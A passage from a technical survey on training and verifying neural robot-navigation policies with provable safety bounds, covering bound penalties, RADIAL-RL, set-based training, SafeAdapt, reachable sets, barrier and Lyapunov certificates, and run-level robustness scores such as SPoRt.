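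When b reached 4.6, none of the five fixed samples was unsafe, although 8% of the region still was. U is 0.4 at that point, so the bound penalty keeps raising b.

U depends only on the weights and the region, so the program can add the penalty to the loss at every update, regardless of where the robot has been. In the earlier example with two routes, the penalty would correct the faulty decisions even if the robot always took the detour.

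PPO can still sample the forbidden action during training, with probability at most 1 / (1 + exp(−U)). This limit is 50% at U = 0 and about 5% at U = −3, so safer exploration requires a larger margin below zero.

For a policy that outputs a speed, the penalty is the amount by which the upper bound on the speed exceeds the limit. The earlier policy, whose speed is 20d − 0.6, reaches 0.4 at d = 0.05. Its penalty is 0.4 if the rule forbids forward motion and 0.2 if the rule allows speeds up to 0.2.

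Training can also end with the penalty still positive, because the reward may outweigh it. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), which puts provable bounds on a robot's motion into the loss, warns that such soft penalties can leave the safety requirement unmet. A positive penalty doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, though, since the bound may be loose.

### How loose bounds restrict the policy

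A loose bound can penalize a policy that already obeys the rule. In the earlier example where driving forward scores 5x and turning scores 5x + 1, the robot always turns, but interval propagation gives U = 5 − 1 = 4. To remove the penalty, training has to flatten the forward score or raise the turning score until the two ranges no longer overlap. The same weights usually affect decisions outside the region, so the robot may also start to turn when the way ahead is clear.

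A similar problem arises when several actions are permitted. Let s, which ranges from −1 to 1, measure how much more free space there is on the left than on the right. Suppose turning left scores s, turning right scores −s and driving forward scores −0.1. At least one turn always scores higher than driving forward, but neither turn does so for every s. A bound that compares driving forward with one turn at a time gives U = −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. Training on this bound would push the robot to turn the same way every time, even towards an obstacle.

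Splitting the region solves both problems. In the first example, splitting it into n equal pieces gives a bound of 5/n − 1 on each, which is negative for six or more pieces. In the second, one split at s = 0 is enough, because turning right scores highest in one half and turning left in the other.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that splits the region only where necessary. The program keeps a list of pieces that together cover the whole region and minimizes the average of max(0, U) over them. If training can't bring a piece's bound below zero, the program replaces that piece with smaller ones. It can also search each piece for counterexamples and add them to the training data. Bound propagation consists of standard operations such as matrix multiplication, so ordinary training software can compute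 the gradient.

Li and colleagues apply this loss to conditions on a controlled system's motion, but it works just as well for single decisions. On a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, they verified the resulting model five times as fast as one trained only on counterexamples.

Splitting adds computation because every piece needs its own bound and gradient, and the number of pieces grows as quickly with the number of inputs as it does in ProVe. Splitting only the difficult pieces helps, but most pieces may be difficult if the policy's decisions depend on many inputs at once.

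### The worst input instead of the unsafe share

U measures how strongly the policy prefers the forbidden action at its worst input, not how much of the region is unsafe. Here are four versions of the one-sensor robot, each of which gives turning a score of 0:

| Score for driving forward | U | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100d − 3 | 2 | 40% |
| d − 0.03 | 0.02 | 40% |
| 0.01 everywhere | 0.01 | 100% |
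| 10 between 0.02 and 0.02001, −1 elsewhere | 10 | 0.02% |

The first two policies make the same decisions, so training can lower the penalty a hundredfold just by shrinking the scores. But shrinking them never brings U below zero by itself, and it makes PPO choose actions more randomly, which usually lowers reward. The sign of U is therefore meaningful, but its size is a poor way to compare finished policies.

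With several pieces, the same calculation also gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Dividing the first policy's region into five equal pieces gives bounds of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Only the last two pieces can contain more than a single tied input, so the violation rate is at most 40%. The average penalty is (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6. If the pieces differ in size, the program must weight them by volume to get the rate. An unweighted average gives more influence to the parts of the region that training has split most finely.

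### RADIAL-RL

Much of the work on bound penalties for learned policies concerns noise in the inputs instead of a safety rule. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced RADIAL-RL, which puts a small region around every state the agent meets. The region contains all inputs that differ from the observed one by at most ε in each component. The training loss is

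κ · L_nom + (1 − κ) · L_adv

where L_nom is the ordinary loss, L_adv uses bounds over the region, and κ sets the balance between them.

For a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value Q for each action, L_adv is the average over states of

Σ D(y) · max(0, upper Q(y) − lower Q(a) + D(y)/2)

Here a is the action taken, y ranges over the other actions, and D(y) is the amount by which Q(a) exceeds Q(y), or zero if it doesn't. Suppose Q(a) is 3 and Q(y) is 1, so D(y) is 2. If noise can lower Q(a) to 2.2 and raise Q(y) to 1.9, the ranges don't overlap, but the gap of 0.3 is smaller than the required margin of 1. The loss is 2 × (1.9 − 2.2 + 1) = 1.4. Multiplying by D(y) keeps the loss small when the two actions are about equally good, because switching between them then does little harm.

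Training started with six million ordinary steps, followed by 4.5 million steps with the bound loss. Over the first four million steps with the bound loss, ε grew gradually from zero to 1/255 of the pixel range. When ε is zero, the bounds equal the network's actual values, so the policy can adapt while the bounds are still tight. A designer could train for a safety property the same way, starting with narrow intervals and widening them to the full region. The proof would cover only the region reached by the end of training.

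Oikarinen and colleagues tested the policies on Atari video games by searching for the noise most likely to change the agent's action. These are the average scores on the game RoadRunner, where SA-DQN is an earlier method that also trains with provable bounds:

| Training | No noise | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
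| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

The noise search only tests the policy, so a better search could find lower scores. The bounds, by contrast, prove that noise of up to 1/255 can't change the action in 99.4% of the RoadRunner states checked. On Pong the share was 89.4%, so training did not bring the penalty to zero everywhere.

The size of the margin matters a lot. The formula above requires half of D. Requiring a quarter or three quarters instead gave these scores:

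| Required margin | BankHeist, no noise | BankHeist, 5/255 | RoadRunner, no noise | RoadRunner, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 D | 1,347.5 | 1,113.5 | 20,385 | 11,220 |
| 0.5 D | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 | 44,495 | 23,820 |
| 0.75 D | 896 | 896 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

With the largest margin, the scores are low and don't change at all with noise. Oikarinen and colleagues think the policy collapsed to a simple one because the requirement was too strict. The policy may have stopped responding to the image altogether, which would make it perfectly robust.

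They also tried a loss that is a strict upper bound on the ordinary loss under noise. On Freeway, the policy trained with this loss scored 21.75 at every noise level, and the bounds certified all of its actions, but the policy trained with the overlap loss scored 33.2 without noise. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), which builds on RADIAL-DQN, also uses the overlap loss because it works better in practice.

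### Tighter bounds do not always train better

The results hardly improved when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced interval propagation with CROWN-IBP, a slower method whose tighter bounds might be expected to reduce this over-restriction. Without noise, the average score rose from 33.2 to 34.0 on Freeway, stayed at 21 on Pong, and fell from 1,349.5 to 1,337.5 on BankHeist and from 44,495 to 35,240 on RoadRunner. Each average appears to cover 20 games played by a single trained network, so the differences may partly reflect chance in training.

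A likely reason is that the penalty steers training towards weights for which interval propagation gives tight bounds, although its bounds can be very loose on an ordinary network. The form of the loss also matters. SA-DQN normally uses tighter bounds, and its loss uses a fixed margin of 1, however close the values of two actions are. When it used interval propagation instead, its score on BankHeist fell from about 1,238 to zero.

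Bounds that are quick to compute keep training time moderate. On ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, a RADIAL agent took about eight hours to train, compared with about four for an ordinary PPO agent. RADIAL can also reduce performance when there is no noise. On the training levels of the game Jumper, it lowered PPO's noise-free score from 8.69 to 6.59. With noise of 5/255, RADIAL scored 6.83 and ordinary PPO scored 3.42.

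The overlap loss needs a separate score for each action, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the strict upper bound for simulated robots with continuous actions. Minimizing this bound raises the lowest probability that noise can give to good actions and lowers the highest it can give to bad ones. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO earned more reward than RADIAL with noise of 0.075 (5,179 compared with 4,480). RADIAL earned more only with noise of 0.15 (4,009 compared with 1,484).

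### Penalizing the size of the output set

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) handle continuous actions by surrounding each observed state with a set of possible noisy readings and propagating the whole set through the policy. The sets are zonotopes, each defined by a centre and a list of directions in which points can deviate from it. Unlike intervals, zonotopes can represent how two neurons vary together.

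For a single output, the simpler version of the method maximizes

Q(s, c) − (η/ε) · ln(width)

where c is the centre of the set of possible actions, Q is the value of taking that action, η is a weight, and the width is the provable range of the action. The robot performs the action at the centre. The first term improves that action, while the second pulls all the other possible actions towards it.

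The logarithm has no lower limit, so training can always reduce this penalty further, whereas max(0, U) stays at zero once U is zero or negative. Suppose the one-sensor robot's speed is 20d − 0.6 and its sensor can be wrong by 0.005 either way. The speed can then vary by 0.2, and the penalty keeps reducing the slope from 20. Only the value term prevents training from making the speed constant.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task, two quadrotor tasks and an inverted pendulum, with networks of two hidden layers and five training runs each. To check the policies, they bounded every state the system could reach during a run. They could verify their policies for noise up to nine times as large as with other training methods. On the navigation task, verification was also much faster:

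| Verifier | Ordinary policy | Set-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | 4.5 s |
| NNV | could not verify | 1,903 s |

The result therefore doesn't depend on using zonotopes for both training and verification. Policies trained on individual worst-case inputs withstood the kind of attack used in training, but their guaranteed worst-case return was no better than that of ordinary policies.

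On the navigation task, ten training epochs took 2.4 seconds with ordinary training, 4.4 seconds with the simpler version, and 12.4 seconds with a version that also propagates sets through the value network. The simpler version produces more cautious policies. A quadrotor trained this way climbed more slowly and reached the goal later, and with little or no noise such policies can do worse than ordinary ones. Wendl and colleagues note that their training guarantees nothing by itself, so a finished policy still needs verification.

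### Robust policies that break the rule

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues explain that robustness and safety can coincide when the input region is a small neighbourhood around one state. This requires the policy's decision at that state to be safe. The one-sensor robot's decision is unsafe at d = 0.045, where driving forward scores 1.5 and turning scores 0. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.005, the forward score is still at least 1. Treating these scores as Q-values, RADIAL's required margin is 0.75, so its penalty is zero. The policy is robust to this noise, but it breaks the rule on every input in the neighbourhood, and the safety penalty max(0, U) is 2.

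A safe policy can also fail a robustness test. For example, a small change in a side laser's reading might make the robot turn right instead of left, but the robot would still obey the rule against driving forward.

The regions also differ greatly in size. Suppose a neuron in the first layer gives each of ten laser readings a weight of 0.5. If noise changes each reading by at most 1/255, the neuron's value can vary over a range of about 0.04. If each reading can take any value from 0 to 1, as in the front-obstacle property, that range is 5, or 127.5 times as wide. Later layers combine these wider ranges, so success with small noise is weak evidence that training would work on a whole safety region.

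Robustness to one kind of noise doesn't ensure robustness to others. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), ordinary policies withstood image compression and changes in brightness, contrast and rotation better than policies trained with RADIAL or a variant of SA-DQN. Oikarinen and colleagues had already acknowledged this limitation of RADIAL and warned that terms like "certified defense" can mislead non-experts.

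### Keeping every update inside a safe set

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) retrains a safe policy for a new task while provably keeping it safe on the old one. It computes bounds over a region of network weights instead of a region of inputs. Every policy whose weights lie in this region obeys the safety rule, so the proof remains valid as training changes the weights within the region.

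Suppose the one-sensor robot starts with w = 100 and b = 6. If training may change w by at most 10 and b by at most 0.4, the largest possible lead for driving forward is 110 × 0.05 − 5.6 = −0.1. Every policy within these limits therefore turns throughout the region. If a PPO update raises w to 115, the program sets it back to 110.

To find such limits for a whole network, the program needs a quantity with a useful gradient. Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability S that the policy gives to the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and

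S > M / (1 + M)

then the most probable action must be safe. Otherwise some unsafe action would have a probability p at least as high as that of each safe action. S could then be at most Mp, while p could be at most 1 − S, and together these limits contradict the inequality. With three safe actions, S has to exceed 75%. A safe policy can fail this test, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The program looks for the largest box of weights in which interval propagation proves the inequality for every state that has an unsafe action.

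They tested this on Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid in which the agent has to avoid holes in the ice. After retraining for a new arrangement of holes, the policies had these safety rates on the original one, averaged over ten training runs:

| Retraining method | States with a safe decision | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% |
| PPO with a penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
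| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three methods solved the new task every time. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task, perhaps because the box left too little room for improvement. SafeAdapt doesn't guarantee that the box contains a good policy for either task.

It also requires a list of every state with an unsafe action, which is easy to produce for a small grid but impossible for continuous laser readings. Replacing the list with input regions would require bounds that hold for all inputs in a region and all permitted weights at once. These bounds would be looser, and Anisimov and colleagues already note that interval propagation gives looser bounds as networks become deeper.

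### Robot navigation and verification after training

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) computes bounds on the policy's outputs only after training. It uses small networks because the verifier's errors accumulate as networks grow, and it describes formal verification as underexplored in reinforcement learning for robot navigation. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains controllers on worst-case inputs and also leaves the proof until after training, when it runs the verifier α,β-CROWN on them.

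Other recent methods use bounds or verification results in training, but apply them to the controlled system's motion. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller together with a certificate of its behaviour. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses unsafe regions found during training to improve a certificate for a small racing car, but relies on a separate verifier for the final proof.

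None of these studies compares a bound penalty with a sampled violation rate on the same robot and safety properties. The TurtleBot3 would suit this comparison because its policies are small and interval propagation takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network. The main uncertainty is whether training could bring U below zero over the whole front-obstacle region without making the robot passive, so an experiment should report the number of targets reached alongside the proved violation rate.

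## Safety measures over a whole run of the robot

A policy can make the right decision everywhere in an input region and still make it too late. Suppose the one-sensor robot has brakes instead of steering, approaches a wall at a speed of 0.04 per step, and crashes if d falls below 0. Driving forward keeps this speed, and each step of braking lowers it by 0.01 after the robot has moved. The robot therefore needs a distance of 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.10 to stop.

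A policy that brakes at 0.05 or below obeys the rule against driving forward between 0 and 0.05 on every input, so its violation rate is zero, but it crashes every time. Conversely, the earlier policy had a violation rate of 60%, but the robot never reached the inputs on which that policy broke the rule.

A safety measure has to account for the robot's motion to tell these policies apart. Three candidates are the overlap between the states the robot might reach and the unsafe states, the violation of a barrier function's conditions, and a score for a recorded run.

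### Reachable states

Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. Starting from a set S₀ of possible start states, a verifier computes sets that satisfy

Sₜ₊₁ ⊇ { f(s, π(s)) : s ∈ Sₜ }

Each set contains every state the robot can be in at that step, and possibly some that it can't. If none of the sets up to step T overlaps the unsafe states, no run of T steps can crash. Calculating the sets requires f or provable limits on it.

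Suppose the policy brakes at 0.15 or below, and the robot starts between 0.40 and 0.44 from the wall. After seven steps it is between 0.12 and 0.16, so it may or may not have to brake. Interval arithmetic then continues as follows:

| Step | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
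| 11 | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.01 |
| 12 | −0.02 to 0.06 | 0 |

The last interval overlaps the unsafe states by 0.02, a quarter of its length. This is a false alarm, because the robot always stops between 0.01 and 0.05 from the wall. The intervals for step 8 include the combination of a distance of 0.08 and a speed of 0.04, which never occurs because a robot at 0.08 has already braked once. Splitting the start states at 0.43 removes the false alarm, because all the robots in each half then start braking at the same step.

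The depth of the overlap, here 0.02, can serve as a simple penalty. This penalty has a useful gradient if the policy also chooses how hard to brake. Raising the braking from 0.01 to about 0.0133 per step brings the penalty to zero, although the robot was already safe at 0.01. The overlap covers 25% of the last interval, but this share is not the probability of a crash, just as the violation rate is not the probability of breaking a rule.

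The error usually grows with the number of steps. Marzari et al. note this in their 2026 survey for the method of Everett et al. (2021), which propagates linear bounds through the closed loop and must split the set of start states to stay precise.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses reachable sets in training to bound the reward rather than the overlap with unsafe states. Its method, CAROL, learns a model of the dynamics while training the policy. At each step, CAROL widens the set of states to allow for sensor noise, propagates the widened set through the policy and the model, and adds the model's measured error to the result.

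In CAROL's worked example, the state starts at 1 and the policy's action equals the state it observes. Each step adds the action to the state, and the reward for that step is the sum of the state before the update and the action. Ignoring random noise that averages zero, the total reward over two steps is 6. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 either way, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the next state between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second action between 1 and 3, so the total reward lies between 4 and 8. CAROL penalizes the gap between the ordinary and worst-case total rewards, which is 2 here, and a Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty's weight to keep the gap below a limit.

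A lower bound on a run's total reward proves safety only if the reward is designed so that every unsafe run falls below that bound. For example, if a crash subtracts 100 and the rest of the run can add at most 50, a run with a crash totals at most −50, so a proved worst-case total above −50 rules out a crash.

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated walking and running robots. They trained with sensor noise of 0.05 or 0.075 but certified the policies for noise of only 1/255, because the bounds loosen at every step. Even so, CAROL gave no good certified reward for the four-legged Ant at 10 steps or for HalfCheetah at 20. A full run of these tasks lasts up to 1,000 steps. The policies did better in ordinary tests against deliberately chosen noise. On HalfCheetah, CAROL's reward was 3,962, compared with 3,410 for RADIAL and 2,315 for the algorithm CAROL builds on. On Walker2d, a method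 related to SA-DQN scored 4,444 and CAROL scored 3,774.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function makes it unnecessary to follow the robot step by step. It assigns a number B to every state, and a proof shows that the robot's motion can never carry B from the safe side of zero to the unsafe side. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, use these conditions, where f is now the rate at which the state x changes:

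1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every start state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. ∂B/∂x · f(x, π(x)) ≤ λB(x) for every state, with a fixed number λ.

The left side of the third condition is the rate at which B changes along the robot's path. The condition implies that B at time t is at most its initial value times exp(λt), so B can't become positive if it starts at or below zero. Checking the conditions once at every state is therefore enough for runs of any length.

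For the braking robot, a natural choice is the braking distance minus the distance to the wall:

B = v(v + 0.01)/0.02 − d

At full speed and a distance of 0.12, B is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02. Braking leaves B unchanged because it shortens the remaining braking distance and the distance to the wall by the same amount. Driving forward raises B by v. Since this robot moves in steps, the third condition simplifies to requiring that if B is at most 0 now, it is also at most 0 after the next step.

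The policy that brakes at 0.05 or below fails this condition. At full speed and a distance of 0.10, B is 0, but the policy drives forward and B rises to 0.04. A policy that brakes at 0.14 or below passes, because at full speed it drives forward only when B is below −0.04. The barrier function thus turns a requirement on the whole run into a limit on single decisions, with a braking distance of 0.14 instead of 0.05.

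The penalty is the amount by which the conditions fail, 0.04 in this example. Wang and colleagues work with policies, dynamics and barrier functions that are all polynomials. After each training run, an optimization program searches for a suitable B and reports c*, the smallest amount by which it has to relax the constraints to find one. The training objective is

maximize (expected return) − w · (c*)²

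with a weight w that grows during training. They can differentiate c* with respect to the policy's parameters, so each update also moves the policy towards one for which a barrier function exists. Once c* reaches zero, the program has found such a function, and with it a proof.

The tests covered four systems with two to six state variables. Two of them, a small mathematical example and a car keeping its lane, had a safety requirement, and the method found a barrier function for both. The comparison method, which trained with a constraint on the distance to the unsafe states, found none, and its policy for the small example entered the unsafe region. For the car and the other two systems, the goal was to settle at a target state. The method found a certificate for all three, while the comparison method found one only for the car.

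A positive c* doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, because a more complicated polynomial might work. Finding a certificate is NP-hard even for a given controller, so the search can also run out of time. The size of the failure also depends on the scale of B. Dividing B by 100 makes every failure 100 times smaller without changing the policy, much as shrinking the action scores lowered the bound penalty. A designer can prevent this by requiring B to be at least 1 on the unsafe states.

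### Training with a verifier in the loop

If the barrier function is a neural network, polynomial methods can no longer solve for it. Marzari and colleagues point out that learned certificates don't remove the burden of verification, because someone then has to verify the certificate. Wang (2023), in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, builds this check into training:

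1. Train the network on points spread evenly over the state space, with 20 passes through the data.
2. Cover the state space with boxes and compute provable bounds for the barrier conditions in each one.
3. Halve every failing box along each dimension and check the pieces, down to a minimum size.
4. Add the centres of the boxes that still fail to the training data.
5. Repeat until no box fails or the loop has run 100 times.

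Wang trains a control barrier function whose third condition requires only that some permitted action keeps the robot safe, not that the policy chooses that action. The trained function can then serve as a filter that changes a policy's action as little as possible.

To train the policy in the same loop, the program would check the condition for the policy's own action and use the loss to update both networks. For the robot that brakes at 0.05, the failing boxes at full speed would cluster between 0.10 and 0.14. Training on them would either change B or make the policy brake earlier.

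If the loop ends without a failing box, the conditions hold throughout the state space, provided that all the bounds are valid. Wang bounds the network's output, its gradient and the robot's motion separately. Combining these bounds as if they were independent makes the result looser but keeps it sound. Wang also allows the motion to be bounded by sampling, but a certificate that relies on samples is not a proof. The loop may also never succeed, even if the network is a valid barrier function. Wang tests the method on an inverted pendulum and a point robot that steers around obstacles, and reports larger safe sets than those of earlier neural barrier functions.

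Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train the controller and its certificate together. They put the failing boxes themselves into the loss, using provable bounds as in the penalties for single decisions, and search each box for counterexamples as well. Their certificate is a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that falls as the system approaches a target state. For every state x in a chosen box with V(x) below a threshold ρ, the next state x′ must lie in the box and satisfy

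V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x)

where κ is a small positive constant. A system that starts with V below ρ can then never leave that region, so V − ρ also acts as a barrier function. In addition, the system settles at the target.

The condition applies only to states where V is below ρ, so training could satisfy it by making V large almost everywhere, which would leave only a tiny region with a guarantee. Shi and colleagues prevent this by adding a loss term that applies whenever too few randomly drawn states have V below ρ.

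The paper compares its method with the previous best one, which trains on individual counterexamples. The last column gives the size of the guaranteed region divided by the volume of the box.

| System | State variables | Verification, earlier method | Verification, Shi and colleagues | Growth of guaranteed region | Share of box guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times | 88% |
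| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 16 times | 1.0% |
| The same with incomplete sensor data | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times | 0.1% |

The improvement is large, but it took a lot of computation for eight variables. Training split about 44,000 boxes into 20 million and proved the condition directly in 94% of them. The verifier α,β-CROWN then examined 2.7 billion more pieces to settle the rest. When it started from the original box instead of the pieces left by training, it had not finished after 12 hours. The guaranteed region still covers only about a thousandth of the box.

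The method also needs known dynamics, which is a problem for a robot without a map. The TurtleBot3's thirteen inputs don't determine the next thirteen, because the next laser readings depend on the shape of obstacles between the beams. A designer would have to add obstacle positions to the state or assume limits on how fast each reading can change.

### Scores for single runs

A recorded run can be scored without any model of the dynamics. In signal temporal logic, operators such as "always" and "eventually" connect the basic statements μ(s) ≥ c. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, each formula also has a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies it with room to spare and negative if the run violates it. For a run s₀, …, s_T, the usual rules are:

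- A single statement scores μ(s) − c.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the run, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.

Suppose the robot must always keep its distance d to the wall at 0 or more and must eventually come within 0.1 of its target. If its smallest distance to the wall is 0.02 and it gets within 0.06 of the target, the two parts score 0.02 and 0.04. The run's score is the smaller of the two, 0.02, so a penalty of max(0, −score) at the end of the run would be zero.

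PPO can use this penalty like any other number the simulator returns. But the score usually depends on a single moment of the run, so it shows little about which earlier decision was wrong. The parts of the score also need comparable units, because the lowest part determines the score.

The score of one run guarantees nothing about any other run. For example, suppose a policy brakes when it reads a distance of 0.12 or less to the wall. If the robot starts at 0.40, it reads exactly 0.12 after seven steps, brakes, and stops 0.02 from the wall, so the run scores 0.02. If it starts at 0.41, it reads 0.13 after seven steps, drives forward one more step and crashes, and the run scores −0.01.

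*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses robustness scores from many runs to bound how often a policy violates a property, then trains a faster policy within a limit derived from that bound. The bound is first calculated for a cautious base policy. If none of its recorded runs has a negative score, the calculation for random samples without violations gives an upper limit ε_base on the probability of a violation in a new run, at a chosen confidence level. Each sample is a whole run, so the result includes the robot's motion and the situations it actually meets. A similar formula allows for a few failed runs.

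The bound carries over to a new policy if that policy never makes any action more than α times as probable as the base policy does. A particular run of T steps is then at most α^T times as probable as before, and so are all the runs that break the property taken together:

ε_new = ε_base · α^T

The training method, Projected PPO, stays within this limit by replacing the new policy's action probabilities at each step with the closest ones that satisfy it. The designer therefore sets a maximum probability of violation in advance, instead of a penalty weight.

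Cloete and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper bound of 0.9% on the probability of failure. With α at 1.12, the bound for the new policy was about 10%, and successful runs became 2% shorter. With α at about 1.25, the bound reached 100%, which made it useless. The bound is very cautious, because 1,000 test runs at each setting in this range put the probability of failure at no more than about 2.5%.

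The exponent T is the main obstacle. To reduce the number of steps in a run, Cloete and colleagues had the robot make decisions only a tenth as often as usual. At the usual rate, a run would have 210 steps instead of 21, and α would have to be about 1.011 to give the same 10% bound, so the new policy could barely differ from the old one.

### When the dynamics model is wrong

A correct safety proof about a model may not hold for the real robot. Suppose the real floor is slippery and each step of braking lowers the speed by only 0.008. The braking distance at full speed is then 0.12 instead of 0.10. The policy that brakes at a distance of 0.14 or less may start braking at 0.11, which is too late to avoid a crash, even though its barrier function is valid for the modelled floor.

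The remedy is to prove the conditions for a range of dynamics. If braking can be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.01 per step, the robot has to brake at 0.16 instead of 0.14. The proof then holds only if the real dynamics stay within that range. If an engineer measures 300 stops on the real floor and none is weaker than 0.008, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of stops there are weaker.

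Wang and colleagues estimate unknown parameters of the dynamics during training, and their certificates hold for the estimates. In their experiments the estimates always approached the true values, but they can't guarantee this. They note that an error of known size could be treated as a disturbance in the proof. Shi and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known exactly.

For reachable sets, the verifier can add the model's error to every step, as CAROL does. In CAROL's experiments, the error stayed within the measured limit with a probability of 90% per step. The theorem behind the method therefore subtracts

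(1 − 0.9^T) · C

from the certified reward, where C is a constant. After 10 steps this is already 65% of C. To keep it at 5% over 1,000 steps, the error limit would have to hold with a probability of about 99.995% per step.

A robustness score measured on the real robot contains no model error, while one measured in a simulator applies only to the simulator. With *SPoRt*, an engineer who has a fast policy trained in simulation and a slower one with a good record on the real robot can use the slower one as the base. The bound for the fast policy then doesn't depend on how accurate the simulator was. However, a useful bound for the slower policy requires hundreds of runs on the physical robot.

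The same theorem can extend a bound from the simulator to the robot, provided the real dynamics don't make any next state much more probable than the simulator does. If the ratio of real to simulated probabilities and the ratio between the policies are both at most 1.05, α is about 1.10. The bound of 0.9% grows to 7% over 21 steps, provided the start states are distributed as in the simulator.

A simulator without randomness fails this condition if the real robot deviates from it at all, because it gives every outcome but one a probability of zero, which makes the ratio infinite. Adding normally distributed noise isn't always enough, because the ratio still has no upper limit if the real outcomes have the same spread but a slightly different average. The simulator's outcomes need a wider spread than the real ones, which also makes α larger. Cloete and colleagues have so far tested *SPoRt*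 only in simulation, so it is still unclear how useful either route is on a physical robot.
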